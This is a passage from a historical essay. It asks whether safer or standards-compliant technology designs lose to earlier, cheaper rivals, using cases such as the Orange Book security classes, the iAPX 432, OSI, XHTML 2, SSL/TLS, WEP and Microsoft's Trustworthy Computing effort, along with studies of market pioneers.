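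In 1983 a new computer security centre within the National Security Agency published the Orange Book, which set out the classes its evaluators could award to commercial products. The centre expected companies to reach class C2 quickly and then B1, which its staff called "training wheels", before moving on to the classes that mattered for serious use. Lipner's figures show how many products reached each class, including new versions of the same product and a few networks and databases.

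| Class | Main addition at this level | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control who has access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system logs what users do and clears old data before reusing the space | 32 |
| B1 | Data carry secrecy labels, and the system enforces rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | The builders document a formal security policy and look for hidden ways to leak data | 6 |
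| B3 | The builders strip the security core of anything it does not need | 5 |
| A1 | The builders prove mathematically that the design follows the security policy | 4 |

Multics was in class B2. In 1982 Schell, by then the centre's deputy director, gave Unix as an example of C1, three classes lower. Class D, for products with minimal protection, was below C1.

#### What A1 required

An A1 system needed the same functions as a B3 system, plus a proof. Its builders first wrote a security policy as a set of mathematical rules. Under the usual policy, someone with a Secret clearance could not read Top Secret files, and a program handling Top Secret data could not write to a Secret file, where people with lower clearances could read the data. The builders then wrote a precise specification of the system and used approved software to prove that the specification obeyed the rules.

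This was less than full formal verification, because nobody had to prove that the finished program matched the specification. Early drafts had included a higher class, A2, that would have required such a proof, but the centre dropped it. Even with one of the better tools of the time, a trained specialist could verify perhaps only two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. At that rate, one person would have needed between 35 and 110 years to verify the roughly 50,000 statements in the VAX security kernel.

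Even proving the design was difficult. At the System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, mathematicians wrote the specification for an early project while a separate team wrote the program. The programmers finished first, and the mathematicians ended up deriving their specification from the code. The company did better on Blacker, a later project to protect a military network, where it taught the programmers the mathematical notation and had the mathematicians check the code. Blacker took from 1984 until 1991 to earn its A1 rating, including five years of evaluation.

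#### Why Digital Equipment cancelled its kernel

Digital Equipment, one of the largest computer makers of the 1980s, tried to bring this level of security to its popular VAX computers. It built a virtual machine monitor, a layer of software that runs complete operating systems in separate compartments. This let customers keep their existing software, as Peterson and colleagues recommend for a "genetic takeover". The security ideas were still useful more than twenty years later, when Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko (2012) drew lessons from the project in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*.

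Digital conceived the project in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but full tests at customers' sites did not begin until late 1989. The tests went very well, and the developers were confident the system could earn an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled it in 1990. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, thought abandoning it made more business sense than selling a product that would lose money.

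By then the VAX models it was designed for were slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers in an office, and potential customers complained. Many customers had also moved from large shared computers to individual workstations. Digital could have fixed these problems, but did not think sales would ever repay the cost. Export rules shrank the market further, because they would probably have blocked many sales even to close NATO allies.

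The security work contributed to the harm from obsolete hardware, missing Ethernet and the move to workstations. It caused at least part of the delay, and a product ready in 1985 would have suffered much less from all three problems. This is the best evidence in the three cases that safety work can make a product too late to sell. Export controls, by contrast, were a penalty the government imposed on secure products, and a different policy would have removed it.

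Honeywell's experience suggests that formal proofs attracted few extra buyers. Its Secure Communications Processor, SCOMP, was the first product to earn an A1 rating. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never recovered its costs. When it planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would expand the market by 5% at most compared with B3. Honeywell dropped the formal proofs and aimed for B3.

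#### Why the government bought so few

Government departments often asked for strong security when they invited bids and then relaxed the requirement. Secure products cost more, and their lengthy evaluation left them out of date by the time they went on sale. Buyers chose newer, cheaper products, and low sales pushed up the price of the secure ones.

A department that chose a weak system risked its own secrets, so an externality does not explain the choice well. A better explanation is that the department could protect its secrets another way, by putting an ordinary computer in a guarded building and giving access only to people with the right clearance. This was inconvenient and expensive, but familiar. The secure product had to compete with this arrangement, and secrets were not necessarily exposed when it lost.

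The Orange Book also required a kind of security that many customers did not need. Banks worried more about unauthorised changes to their records than about keeping Top Secret files from people with Secret clearance. Lipner describes a military experiment in which a message system with the standard secrecy rules was almost unusable. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that the Orange Book's classes were explicitly for standalone computers, although networks were already spreading. Poor sales of Orange Book products are therefore weak evidence that customers did not value security in general.

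The companies' estimates of how much security would slow their machines also deserve some scepticism. IBM's security product for mainframes left old data in reused storage, where another user might read it. IBM's engineers thought clearing the data would slow the machine too much, and the product received only a C1 rating. A competing product for the same mainframes cleared old data and earned the higher C2 rating at about the same time.

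The programme had more success when it set a lower standard. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems by 1992. Most major suppliers submitted their standard operating systems for evaluation, and completed evaluations of all classes rose from three in 1988 to 17 in 1994. Because suppliers added the security features to their ordinary products, other customers got them too. Government purchasing could evidently change the whole market when the requirement was modest and every bidder had to meet it.

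However, a rating did not guarantee much safety. When independent researchers began looking for flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, they found that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. Lipner thinks the programme did more harm than good, partly because it diverted researchers and companies into paperwork and features that customers never used. He helped review the Orange Book and later cancelled the VAX kernel, so he is well informed but not neutral. Karger and Schell are more positive about the top class, pointing out that GEMSOS, another A1 security kernel, worked successfully on the open internet.

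### The iAPX 432 and the 8086

Intel began work on the iAPX 432 processor in 1975. Programs on the 432 handled data as objects and could use an object only through an access descriptor, a protected record of what they were allowed to do with it. The hardware checked each use. This was a form of the capability-based security that Peterson and colleagues favour. Intel also wanted the hardware to do work that software normally did, so that programmers could carry out complicated operations with few instructions. Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* (2026) describes the 432 as one of the most extreme attempts at such a design.

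The project ran late, and in 1976 Intel started on a simpler chip, the 8086, as a stopgap. It went on sale in 1978, three years before the 432, which failed commercially. The 8086 had no memory protection, so any program could overwrite any other program or the operating system. IBM chose a version of it for the first IBM PC in 1981, which gave software companies a strong reason to write for it.

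It was also slow. In benchmarks from early 1982, it ran at roughly a quarter of the speed of the 80286, Intel's next major chip in the 8086 line, at the same clock rate. The 80286 also had hardware protection, though less elaborate, which suggests that protection did not account for all of the difference in speed.

Robert Colwell and colleagues investigated the causes in *Performance Effects of Architectural Complexity in the Intel 432*, which Cantrill (2008), in *Revisiting the Intel 432*, calls one of his favourite papers on computer systems. According to a summary by Smotherman, in *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*, they found that:

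- The compiler, which translated programs into instructions for the chip, produced such poor code that the 432 lost 25–35% of its throughput.
- Weaknesses in the instruction set, the list of operations that the chip could perform, cost another 5–10%.
- Neither loss had anything to do with the way the 432 handled objects.

Together these losses total 30% to 45%. Removing them would have made the 432 about 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast, still less than half the speed of the 80286. The estimate is rough because the benchmarks and Colwell's measurements used different programs, but it shows that a better compiler would not have been enough to match the 80286.

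Colwell and colleagues thought that changes to the hardware could recover more of the speed. The chip had no registers (small, fast stores inside a processor) for local data, and its connections to memory were too narrow. It also needed a cache for access descriptors, to avoid repeatedly fetching them from memory. Smith (2015), in *resurrecting the Intel iAPX-432 32-bit microprocessor*, summarises their conclusion that the architecture itself slowed the chip much less than Intel's implementation of it did.

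Some of Intel's choices were not mistakes, though, because manufacturers in the late 1970s could not make a chip large enough for everything the design needed. The 432's main processor already took up two chips. A descriptor cache reduces the slowdown from protection, but in 1981 there was very little room for one. Protection therefore slowed the 432 more than it would have a few years later, even if most of the slowness had other causes. A hobbyist's benchmark on a rebuilt machine, which Hackaday reported in May 2026, also suggests that the chip did not wholly deserve its terrible reputation.

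The 432 would probably have lost even if its protection had added no overhead, because it was late, needed more chips and had a bad compiler. Trying to put so much into hardware, including protection, surely contributed to the delay. But soon afterwards, in 1982, Intel released the 80286, a simpler chip with basic protection.

The hardware repair therefore took only four years, but software took much longer to use it. Most PCs ran DOS, an operating system for the unprotected 8086, and DOS programs relied on free use of the whole machine. As late as 2002, Karger and Schell wrote that operating systems almost never used the segment protection in Intel's chips unless they were built specifically for security. One exception was GEMSOS, which earned its A1 rating on this family of processors. Meanwhile, PC owners had to cope with viruses, including the kind that infects a computer as it starts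 up, which Karger and Schell had foreseen in 1974.

### The three cases compared

| | Multics and Unix | A1 systems and ordinary computers | iAPX 432 and 8086 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which came first? | Multics, the more secure system | Ordinary computers, by several years | The 8086, by three years |
| What did security cost? | Unclear for Multics as sold; a verified kernel would have been noticeably slower | Years of proof and evaluation, which left products out of date | Some speed and probably some delay, but less speed than other design choices cost |
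| Why did the rival win? | Much cheaper hardware and easy licensing | Lower prices, newer technology, export rules and little demand for secrecy labels | It was earlier, faster and simpler, and IBM chose it |
| Was the rival repaired? | Partly, over about thirty years | Most major suppliers reached C2, but this did not make their products resist attack better | Intel added protection in 1982, but most software left it unused for years |
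| Who bore the harm? | Largely people who used networks later | Mainly the agencies that bought the computers | PC owners |
| Would the secure design have lost anyway? | Almost certainly | Perhaps not, with faster evaluation and looser export rules | Probably |

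## What happened when the standards-compliant version came second?

In some contests over standards, a committee spent years on a specification while someone else released a working product. The committee's version sometimes failed and sometimes took over, and the length of the delay did not reliably predict the outcome. TLS, the standard way to encrypt web traffic, was about as late as the OSI network protocols, but only TLS won.

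| Purpose | Earlier version | Later version | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking computers in networks | TCP/IP, 1980 | OSI, 1984 | Four years for the basic model, longer for products | OSI failed by the mid-1990s |
| Writing web pages | HTML 4, 1997 | XHTML 2, first draft 2002 | Never finished | HTML5 won |
| Fast dial-up modems | x2 and K56flex, early 1997 | V.90, September 1998 | About a year and a half | V.90 replaced both |
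| Encrypting web traffic | SSL 2.0, 1995 | TLS, January 1999 | About four years | TLS replaced SSL |
| Browsing the web | Internet Explorer 6, 2001 | Firefox, 2004, and later browsers | Three years | Newer browsers took over by 2012 |

### OSI and the government mandates

X.400 email was part of Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a much larger set of rules meant to let computers from any manufacturer exchange data. OSI's rival was TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that still carries internet traffic.

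The historian Andrew Russell describes the contest in *OSI*, an article in IEEE Spectrum. In 1975 Vint Cerf, who co-designed TCP/IP, and the French engineer Louis Pouzin submitted a network design to the CCITT, the telephone committee that later produced X.400. The committee rejected it as too risky and untested. Cerf gave up on international standards and went to work for ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he and Robert Kahn could develop TCP/IP with a small group of contractors. So the faster rival existed partly because a standards body had rejected Cerf and Pouzin's design.

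The OSI committee held its first full meeting in 1978, with delegates from ten countries. Each standard had to pass through four stages of approval, and delegates argued over details as small as whether to write "you will comply" or "you should comply". Computer engineers wanted to send every packet of data independently, as the internet does. Telephone engineers wanted to set up a connection first, as in a phone call. They never settled the dispute, so OSI included both options and became larger and more complicated. IBM, which had its own network products to protect, steered the discussions to suit its business.

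Governments supported OSI anyway. According to Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government opposed adopting the internet, which they saw as non-standard American technology. Even the US government, which had paid for TCP/IP, told its agencies to specify OSI when they bought network products. *GOSIP overview*, a government technical report, dates the rule to February 1989 and its enforcement to 15 August 1990. Digital Equipment had also moved its network products to OSI in 1987, according to the Computer History Museum.

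The government enforced the rule for less than five years. In May 1995 the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced the rule's end in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2*, which let agencies choose among open standards, including the internet's.

By the time enforcement began, many engineers had lost patience with OSI. Brian Carpenter, an OSI supporter, received a standing ovation at a 1989 meeting for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" Companies could use TCP/IP for free, but had to buy the OSI standards on paper, one copy at a time. In *OSI*, a message to an internet history mailing list, Chiappa (2013) accepts most of Russell's account but puts more weight on TCP/IP's head start, since people join a network to reach those already on it.

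The C2 security rule of the same period worked much better. Suppliers could meet it by adding modest features to products they already sold, whereas the OSI rule called for a different set of protocols, and agencies could still buy TCP/IP products. TCP/IP also had a mandate, which was more forceful than OSI's. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on its network, so contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. ARPA had already helped pay for versions that ran on popular operating systems, including Unix. TCP/IP was cheap for its users largely because American taxpayers had covered the cost, so the market's preference for a cheap design only partly explains its victory.

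Security had little to do with the outcome. It was not among the aims NIST listed for the OSI rule, which were to connect different makers' computers, cut costs, spread advanced technology and encourage commercial products. The International Organization for Standardization did not publish a security architecture for OSI until 1989, and TCP/IP at first neither encrypted data nor checked who had sent it. The case is good evidence that official approval is not enough to make a late standard succeed, but not that safety work delayed it.

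TCP/IP then created a lock-in problem for its own engineers. By 1992 they could see that the internet would eventually run out of addresses, and several of their leaders recommended considering an OSI protocol with room for more. In *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* (2014), Russell quotes the engineers' motto from that year, "rough consensus and running code". In his magazine article, he says that hundreds of them protested loudly and sacked their leaders. In *OSI* (2013), Crocker, who sat on the group that steered internet standards at the time, calls this account a gross mischaracterisation. He thinks the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance, and that people objected mainly because the leaders had chosen it before the evaluation was over.

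The engineers defined their own replacement, IPv6, in 1996. A computer that has only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that has only the older version, IPv4, so nobody could safely abandon IPv4. In 2013, IPv6 carried about 1% of internet traffic.

### XHTML 2 and the forgiving browser

Authors write web pages in HTML, which uses tags to mark headings, links and so on. If an author forgets a tag or closes two tags in the wrong order, the browser still displays its best guess at what the author intended, so authors seldom notice their mistakes. In the "How Did We Get Here?" chapter of *Dive Into HTML5*, Mark Pilgrim cites estimates that more than 99% of web pages contain at least one error.

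The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, saw this as a fundamental flaw. From 1998 it tried to move the web to XHTML, a version of HTML that followed the stricter rules of a language called XML. Under those rules, a browser that finds a single misplaced tag must stop and show an error message. XHTML 1.0 had a loophole that let authors write in the new style while browsers still processed the page under HTML's looser rules, and most of those who adopted XHTML used it. Version 1.1 closed the loophole in 2001, and very few people used that version. XHTML 2 kept the strict rules and was also incompatible with existing pages.

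In June 2004 Mozilla and Opera, two browser makers, asked the W3C to extend HTML instead. Brendan Eich of Mozilla called the gulf between the existing web and the new XML standards "uncrossable". Participants at a W3C workshop voted the proposal down. Eight supported it, while Pilgrim counts 11 votes against and the STC, an association of technical writers, counts 14. People from Mozilla, Opera and Apple then set up their own group and began work on what became HTML5.

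Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web and founder of the W3C, conceded in October 2006 that the attempt to switch the world to XML all at once had not worked. In July 2009 the W3C announced in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about the future of XHTML* that it would let the XHTML 2 group expire at the end of the year. Sivonen, who was paid to work on HTML5, wrote in *An Unofficial Q&A about the Discontinuation of the XHTML2 WG* (2009) that none of the five leading browsers supported XHTML 2 by then. Pemberton replied in *XHTML2* (2009) that the language was not dead and that work would carry on elsewhere, but no major browser ever adopted it.

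Strict rules might have made the web somewhat safer. A site that lets strangers post comments has to remove any hidden program code from them. If browsers repair broken tags in different ways, code that looks harmless to the site's filter may still run in a visitor's browser. HTML5 dealt with much of this problem without requiring authors to correct their pages. Its designers spent about five years working out how browsers handled errors, then specified one method for all of them. The resulting standard was untidy. W3C's *HTML 5* (2009), a draft of the standard, states that browser bugs had often become official rules because so many pages relied on them. It also lists "willful violations" of other standards where following them would have broken existing pages. But browser makers could adopt HTML5, unlike XHTML 2.

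Pilgrim concludes that "the ones that win are the ones that ship." His best example is the tag that puts a picture in a web page. Marc Andreessen, who was writing an early browser, proposed it on 25 February 1993. Others suggested more general designs that would also have handled sound and video. On 12 March he told them that he was close to releasing his own version, and the web still uses it. The tag originally had no way to supply a description for people who could not see the picture, so others had to add one later. Pilgrim also notes that several earlier systems for linked documents shipped and are now largely forgotten, so shipping is necessary but not enough.

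### Late versions that took over

In early 1997, modem makers began selling two incompatible kinds of modem that could receive data over a telephone line at up to 56,000 bits per second. 3Com's U.S. Robotics business sold one kind, x2, and Rockwell and Lucent backed the other, K56flex. A modem reached full speed only if the internet provider used the same kind.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, began work on a common standard, V.90, in March 1997 and agreed on the technical details on 6 February 1998. ITU's *Agreement reached on 56K Modem standard* (1998) calls this its fastest progress ever on a modem standard. The ITU formally approved V.90 in September. The standard combined the two competing proposals, and the backers of both had promised to adopt it quickly. Some owners could convert their modems with new software. By April 1999 the contest was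 over and prices were falling, according to Route Fifty's *V.90 modems* (1999).

V.90 came second because the ITU wrote it in response to products already on sale. The makers of x2 and K56flex had not saved time by ignoring a standard, because none existed yet. Many standards are written in response to existing products, and in such cases the order of arrival isn't evidence of how burdensome compliance is.

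#### SSL and TLS

Encryption on the web also began as a company's product. Netscape, the leading browser maker of the mid-1990s, wanted to let people send credit card numbers safely. *TLS*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, describes a stronger option in which customers would digitally sign each purchase, so that a merchant could prove in court what they had agreed to buy. But every customer would have needed a digital certificate tied to a credit card, and Netscape was not a bank. Netscape instead encrypted the connection between browser and shop, using a protocol called Secure Sockets Layer (SSL).

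Visa and Mastercard tried the stronger approach from 1996 under the name Secure Electronic Transaction. Customers had to install special software and obtain certificates, merchants had to change their systems, and the scheme never caught on. This is a fairly clear example of a safer design losing because it was harder to use. American law already capped cardholders' fraud losses at $50, so customers had little reason to make the effort.

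Netscape used the first version of SSL only internally and released version 2.0 in 1995. Microsoft soon offered a rival that it said fixed some of SSL's weaknesses. According to O'Reilly's *The SSL/TLS Protocol*, other companies complained that Microsoft was not interested in working with standards bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's standards, started preparing its own version of SSL in 1995, and Netscape released SSL 3.0 in 1996. O'Reilly's *TLS Standards Activities* dates an IETF draft to March 1997 and describes the design as very similar to SSL 3.0, with a few changes to the cryptography. The IETF published it as Transport Layer Security (TLS) in January 1999.

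TLS replaced SSL because the two designs were largely the same and one program could support both. That compatibility also kept the weak versions in use. If a connection using TLS failed, many browsers tried again with SSL 3.0, so an attacker could deliberately make the first attempt fail and then exploit flaws in the older protocol. The POODLE attack of 2014 worked this way, 15 years after the safer version became available. In the DROWN attack of 2016, researchers used servers that still accepted SSL 2.0 to break TLS connections. Entrust's *SSL vs. TLS* (2019) credits these two attacks with ending browser support for SSL, and observes that old standards stay in use until someone or some incident forces them out.

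#### Internet Explorer 6

In 1998 Netscape decided to discard its ageing browser code and build a new engine that would follow the published standards properly. Netscape 6 came out in November 2000, more than three years after version 4, and was slow and unreliable. Between the two releases Microsoft, which gave Internet Explorer away with Windows, took most of Netscape's users. The rewrite contributed to that loss, but a free browser already on the computer would have been hard to beat in any case.

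Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in August 2001. It implemented several published standards incorrectly or incompletely, but by 2004 Internet Explorer had more than 90% of users, so designers built pages to suit it. That year, a writer at SitePoint predicted that the browser would stay unchanged for many years and was very unlikely to lose much market share.

Firefox 1.0 arrived in November 2004, using the engine from Netscape's rewrite, and within about five years it had roughly 30% of the market. It was free, blocked pop-up advertisements and let people open several pages in one window. Security also helped Firefox. In 2004 the US government's computer emergency team suggested switching browsers as one defence against a serious flaw in Internet Explorer. The German and French authorities gave similar advice in January 2010, after attackers used another flaw to break into Google. Google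 released Chrome in 2008, and by StatCounter's measure of web traffic it overtook Internet Explorer worldwide in May 2012, almost eleven years after the release of Internet Explorer 6.

In the meantime, much of the burden fell on web designers, who often had to write extra code for Microsoft's browser. Browser makers spent thousands and thousands of hours, by Pilgrim's estimate, copying one another's handling of broken pages. The problem was particularly bad in South Korea. American export rules limited the encryption in browsers in the late 1990s, so the country developed its own cipher, and banks delivered it through ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that worked only in Internet Explorer. This was meant to make banking safer, but it tied Korean customers to an insecure browser well into the 2010s.

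Most people elsewhere could switch fairly easily. They could install Firefox alongside Internet Explorer and go back whenever a page didn't work, and nobody they knew had to switch with them. TLS and V.90 also let people change one at a time while the old equipment kept working. OSI and XHTML 2 were much less compatible with what people already used. All three late versions that took over were compatible with existing systems, but compatibility is not enough on its own, since Digital's secure VAX kernel ran customers' existing software and still failed.

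### Careful arithmetic before the standard

Intel carefully designed the 8087, a chip that did floating-point arithmetic for the 8086 processor. It went on sale in 1980, five years before the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) approved IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic.

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in "floating-point" form, as a few significant digits and an exponent. In the 1970s each manufacturer did this differently, so the same program could give different answers on different machines. On some computers a number could test as nonzero and then cause a division-by-zero error. Programmers protected themselves with odd tricks, such as multiplying a number by 1 before using it.

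The most controversial part of the new standard concerned very small numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three digits, and the smallest number it can store in the normal way is 1.00 × 10⁻⁹. Subtracting 1.02 × 10⁻⁹ from 1.05 × 10⁻⁹ should give 0.03 × 10⁻⁹. The simple solution is to replace this result with zero, but then a program may check that two numbers are different, divide by their difference, and fail. With "gradual underflow", the computer stores 0.03 × 10⁻⁹ with fewer accurate digits, so a difference is zero only when the two numbers are equal.

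William Kahan, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, advised Intel on the chip. By his account, he first suggested copying Digital Equipment's arithmetic, which was already good, but John Palmer of Intel wanted the best available because the company hoped to sell to a mass market. Many of those buyers would not know enough about rounding errors to guard against them.

The IEEE committee began meeting in 1977, while Intel was still designing the chip, and Kahan and two colleagues gave it a proposal that resembled Intel's plans. Digital wanted a standard based on its own computers and argued that gradual underflow would be too complicated and slow. George Taylor, a student at Berkeley, showed that designers could add gradual underflow to one of Digital's machines at reasonable cost. Digital then asked an outside expert, G. W. Stewart, to assess it, and in 1981 he supported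 it. Several chip makers were selling products based on the draft well before the IEEE approved the standard in 1985.

The 8087 was expensive to make, with more transistors than the 8086 itself. But it could do floating-point arithmetic up to a hundred times faster than software running on the 8086 alone, and IBM put an empty socket for it in the first PC. Customers bought it mainly for speed, and with it they got careful arithmetic, a protection few would have known to ask for. Less careful arithmetic has survived where mistakes matter less, as in graphics. Many graphics chips have replaced very small numbers with zero to save time.

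### An insecure standard

The IEEE also published the first Wi-Fi standard, in 1997. It included an encryption method called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), which was supposed to make a wireless network about as private as a wired one. Manufacturers who followed the standard exactly sold equipment that attackers could break into.

WEP encrypted each packet of data by combining it with a stream of apparently random bits generated from a secret key. This is safe only if no two packets use the same stream. If two do, an attacker can combine them to cancel out the stream, and can then read one packet if they know the contents of the other. To vary the stream, WEP added a 24-bit number to the key for each packet, which had about 16.8 million possible values. A busy network sending 1,500-byte packets at 11 million bits per second would use them all in about five hours. If the equipment chose the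 numbers at random, a repeat became more likely than not after about 5,000 packets, or roughly five seconds.

In 2001 Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner described this problem and several others. The same year Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed how to recover the key itself, and free programs soon let amateurs do it. By 2007 researchers could find a key in under a minute. The original keys were only 40 bits long because of American export rules, but the repeated streams were a design mistake. Few cryptographers had examined WEP before the IEEE published it.

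The IEEE finished a proper replacement for WEP in June 2004, seven years after the original standard. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an association of manufacturers, had already begun certifying equipment for Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA) in 2003. WPA used the parts of the new standard that were ready, and many owners could install it as a software update. It had weaknesses, but it was much better than WEP. Releasing the incomplete version first was also the safer choice, because waiting would have left users with WEP's easily broken encryption for another year.

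Many businesses were slow to replace WEP. TJX, an American retailer, was still doing so in 2005 when thieves entered its network through the poorly protected Wi-Fi at one of its stores. They went on to steal details of at least 45 million payment cards. The card industry's security rules did not ban WEP completely until the end of June 2010, nine years after researchers had shown how to break it.

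## How often does the better or safer design win?

Multics, OSI and the iAPX 432 are well known partly because they failed. Few people tell the story of the floating-point standard, which won and is now taken for granted. Nobody appears to have compiled a full list of contests between a safer design and a cheaper one, so we can't estimate from anecdotes how often the safer design wins.

Selective retelling can make safer designs seem to lose far more often than they do. Suppose the safer design wins 60 contests out of 100, and writers retell half of the defeats but only one in twelve of the victories. Readers will see 20 defeats and 5 victories, and conclude that safer designs lose four times in five. Safer designs can also seem to lose less often than they do, because nobody counts a design that a company abandons before launch when a rival already has the market. Few people would know about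 Digital's VAX kernel, for example, if its developers had not written about it.

Marketing researchers have tried to get better evidence by choosing the markets first and then finding out who won. They studied brands and product quality, so their results are relevant to arrival and lock-in but barely to repair.

### Do the first companies stay ahead?

Until the early 1990s, most studies found that the first company in a market had a lasting lead, with about 30% of sales. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, explained that this figure was unreliable because the main databases left out failed companies and relied on managers to say when their own business had entered the market. In one database, 52% of businesses called themselves pioneers, including several competitors selling the same product.

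People also tend to remember the winners. In the 1960s a financial magazine praised Howard Johnson's as the pioneer of restaurant franchising and the industry's most remarkable success. Most people today would guess that the magazine was describing McDonald's.

Golder and Tellis therefore relied on 450 articles and 125 books written at the time. For 36 kinds of product, from dishwashers to personal computers, they identified the first company to sell it and checked how its brand was doing in about 1990. They also identified the early leader, the brand with the largest share when the market first began to grow quickly.

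| Position in about 1990 | First to sell | Early leader |
|---|---|---|
| Brand had left the market | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Brand led the market | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered their markets an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. For example, MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, but IBM, which entered in 1981, led the market in 1990.

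The choice of products probably makes pioneers look more successful than they were. Golder and Tellis picked seven of the 36 products because they had famous pioneers, and took another 12 from a list of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923. Nineteen of those 25 brands still led in 1983, so a lead can last sixty years. But the leader was also the first to sell in only one of the 12 markets, vegetable shortening, even though people often cite the list as proof that pioneers last.

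The table does not show that waiting is the better plan, because a brand counts as an early leader only if it is already succeeding, whereas a pioneer counts however badly it did. The results also depend on how broadly one defines a market. Xerox entered the copier market nine years after 3M's Thermofax, but it was a pioneer in plain-paper copying. A critic quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1996) thought the 47% failure rate was overstated, because many start-ups disappear when their owners sell them at a profit.

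A bigger limitation for the argument about AI is that the study follows brands, while lock-in concerns designs. IBM overtook MITS, but the first IBM PC had no more memory protection than the MITS machine, so the change of leader did not improve safety. Pioneers in the post-war markets also typically led for about five years, which is long enough for an unsafe product to do serious harm.

### Does quality beat popularity?

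Sixteen years later Gerard Tellis returned to the question with two other colleagues in *Does Quality Win?* (Tellis, Yin and Niraj, 2009). The paper covered 19 markets for software, internet services and microprocessors in the 1980s and 1990s, where network effects should be strong. Two raters turned reviews in computer magazines into yearly quality scores. The researchers measured the size of a brand's network by its market share over the previous three years, which is roughly how long people kept software before replacing it.

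Market leaders kept their lead for only 3.8 years on average. The study found 34 cases where one brand overtook another in market share, and compared them with the quality scores.

- In 6 cases the rising brand became the better one in the same year.
- In 17 it had become the better one a few years earlier.
- In 7 it had been better all along.
- In 4 there was no connection with quality.

Microsoft's Excel spreadsheet is typical. It passed Lotus in quality in 1989 and in market share in 1993.

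The rising brand was therefore the better one in 30 of 34 cases, or 88%. The researchers started from cases where the lead changed hands, so this figure is not the rate at which better products win. Even if quality had no influence, the rising brand would be the better one about half the time by chance.

Another analysis by Tellis and colleagues avoids this problem by following pairs of brands year by year after the lead in quality changed. Each extra point of quality advantage, on a scale that runs up to 10, raised the odds of overtaking in a given year by 37%. The relative size of the two networks made no clear difference, though network size did matter in other tests. They call quality the stronger influence partly because its effect was statistically clearer, but a clearer effect is not necessarily a larger one. Past quality predicted market share, but past market share did not predict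 quality, so the reviewers were probably not just praising whatever was popular.

The journal printed several replies. In *Quality May Not Win*, Ratchford (2009) points out that the sample omits products that companies never launched because the leader looked unbeatable. He also thinks operating systems are the most likely place to find lock-in. By then, Windows and its predecessor DOS had dominated for more than 25 years without being demonstrably better than their rivals. Tellis and colleagues had counted the switch from DOS to Windows as a win for quality, although Microsoft made both and Windows could run DOS programs. They had also treated Apple's Macintosh as a separate market, which excluded the most obvious challenger.

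In another reply, Steven Shugan adds that a late product has to beat a standard that keeps rising, and that failure rates omit companies that try and give up. His example is 3dfx, once the leading maker of graphics cards, which went bankrupt after releasing a new generation several months late. *Why Quality May Not Always Win* (Gretz and Basuroy, 2013) repeated the test on American video games from 1995 to 2007. Quality and network size both mattered again, but their influence varied over the life of each generation of products.

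These studies suggest that buyers will leave a popular product when they can see a better one, which favours Liebowitz and Margolis over David in the QWERTY dispute. But neither study measures safety, because the magazines scored things that buyers notice, such as speed, reliability and ease of use. By that measure, Internet Explorer was the better product when it defeated Netscape, although governments later advised people to stop using Internet Explorer. Hidden security flaws would have barely affected the scores, and harm to third parties would not have affected them at all.

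Evidence about safety itself has to come from individual cases. In some of these the careful builder did well, as Waymo has among driverless-car companies. A few chosen cases, whether successes or failures, cannot show how often safer designs win, but the successes can show what made success possible.

### Microsoft after 2002

Microsoft took over its main market with insecure products and repaired them afterwards. In July 2001 a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) called Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. It got in through a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server software, the kind of flaw that Multics had made difficult to exploit. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September, and the consultancy Gartner advised businesses hit by both to look for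 a different web server. A free alternative, Apache, already ran most websites.

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent all employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", telling them to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 engineers took security training and searched the code for flaws. The company put the cost at around $100 million. It also switched off many features by default, because attackers cannot exploit a service that isn't running.

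In 2004 Microsoft made a set of security checks compulsory for most of its products. Steven Lipner, who had cancelled the VAX security kernel in 1990, helped design them. The checks required much less than an A1 rating did. Engineers had to list the likely attacks on a design, run automated tools on the code and have specialists review the product before release, but they did not need mathematical proofs.

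The results were good but incomplete. Over comparable periods after release, Microsoft published 62 bulletins about serious flaws in Windows 2000 and 24 about Windows Server 2003, the first version released after the review. But the review missed the flaw that the Blaster worm exploited in August 2003, less than four months after Windows Server 2003 went on sale. Microsoft then moved programmers from the next version of Windows to a free update for Windows XP, which came out in August 2004 and turned on a firewall by default. This helped delay Windows Vista, which did not reach shops until January 2007.

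The delay did Microsoft little harm, because nearly all PC owners stayed with Windows while they waited. Lock-in helped the repair here, because a company with more than 90% of a market can stop work for two months, which a start-up in a close race might not survive. Microsoft turned to security after it had won the market, as Anderson's theory predicts.

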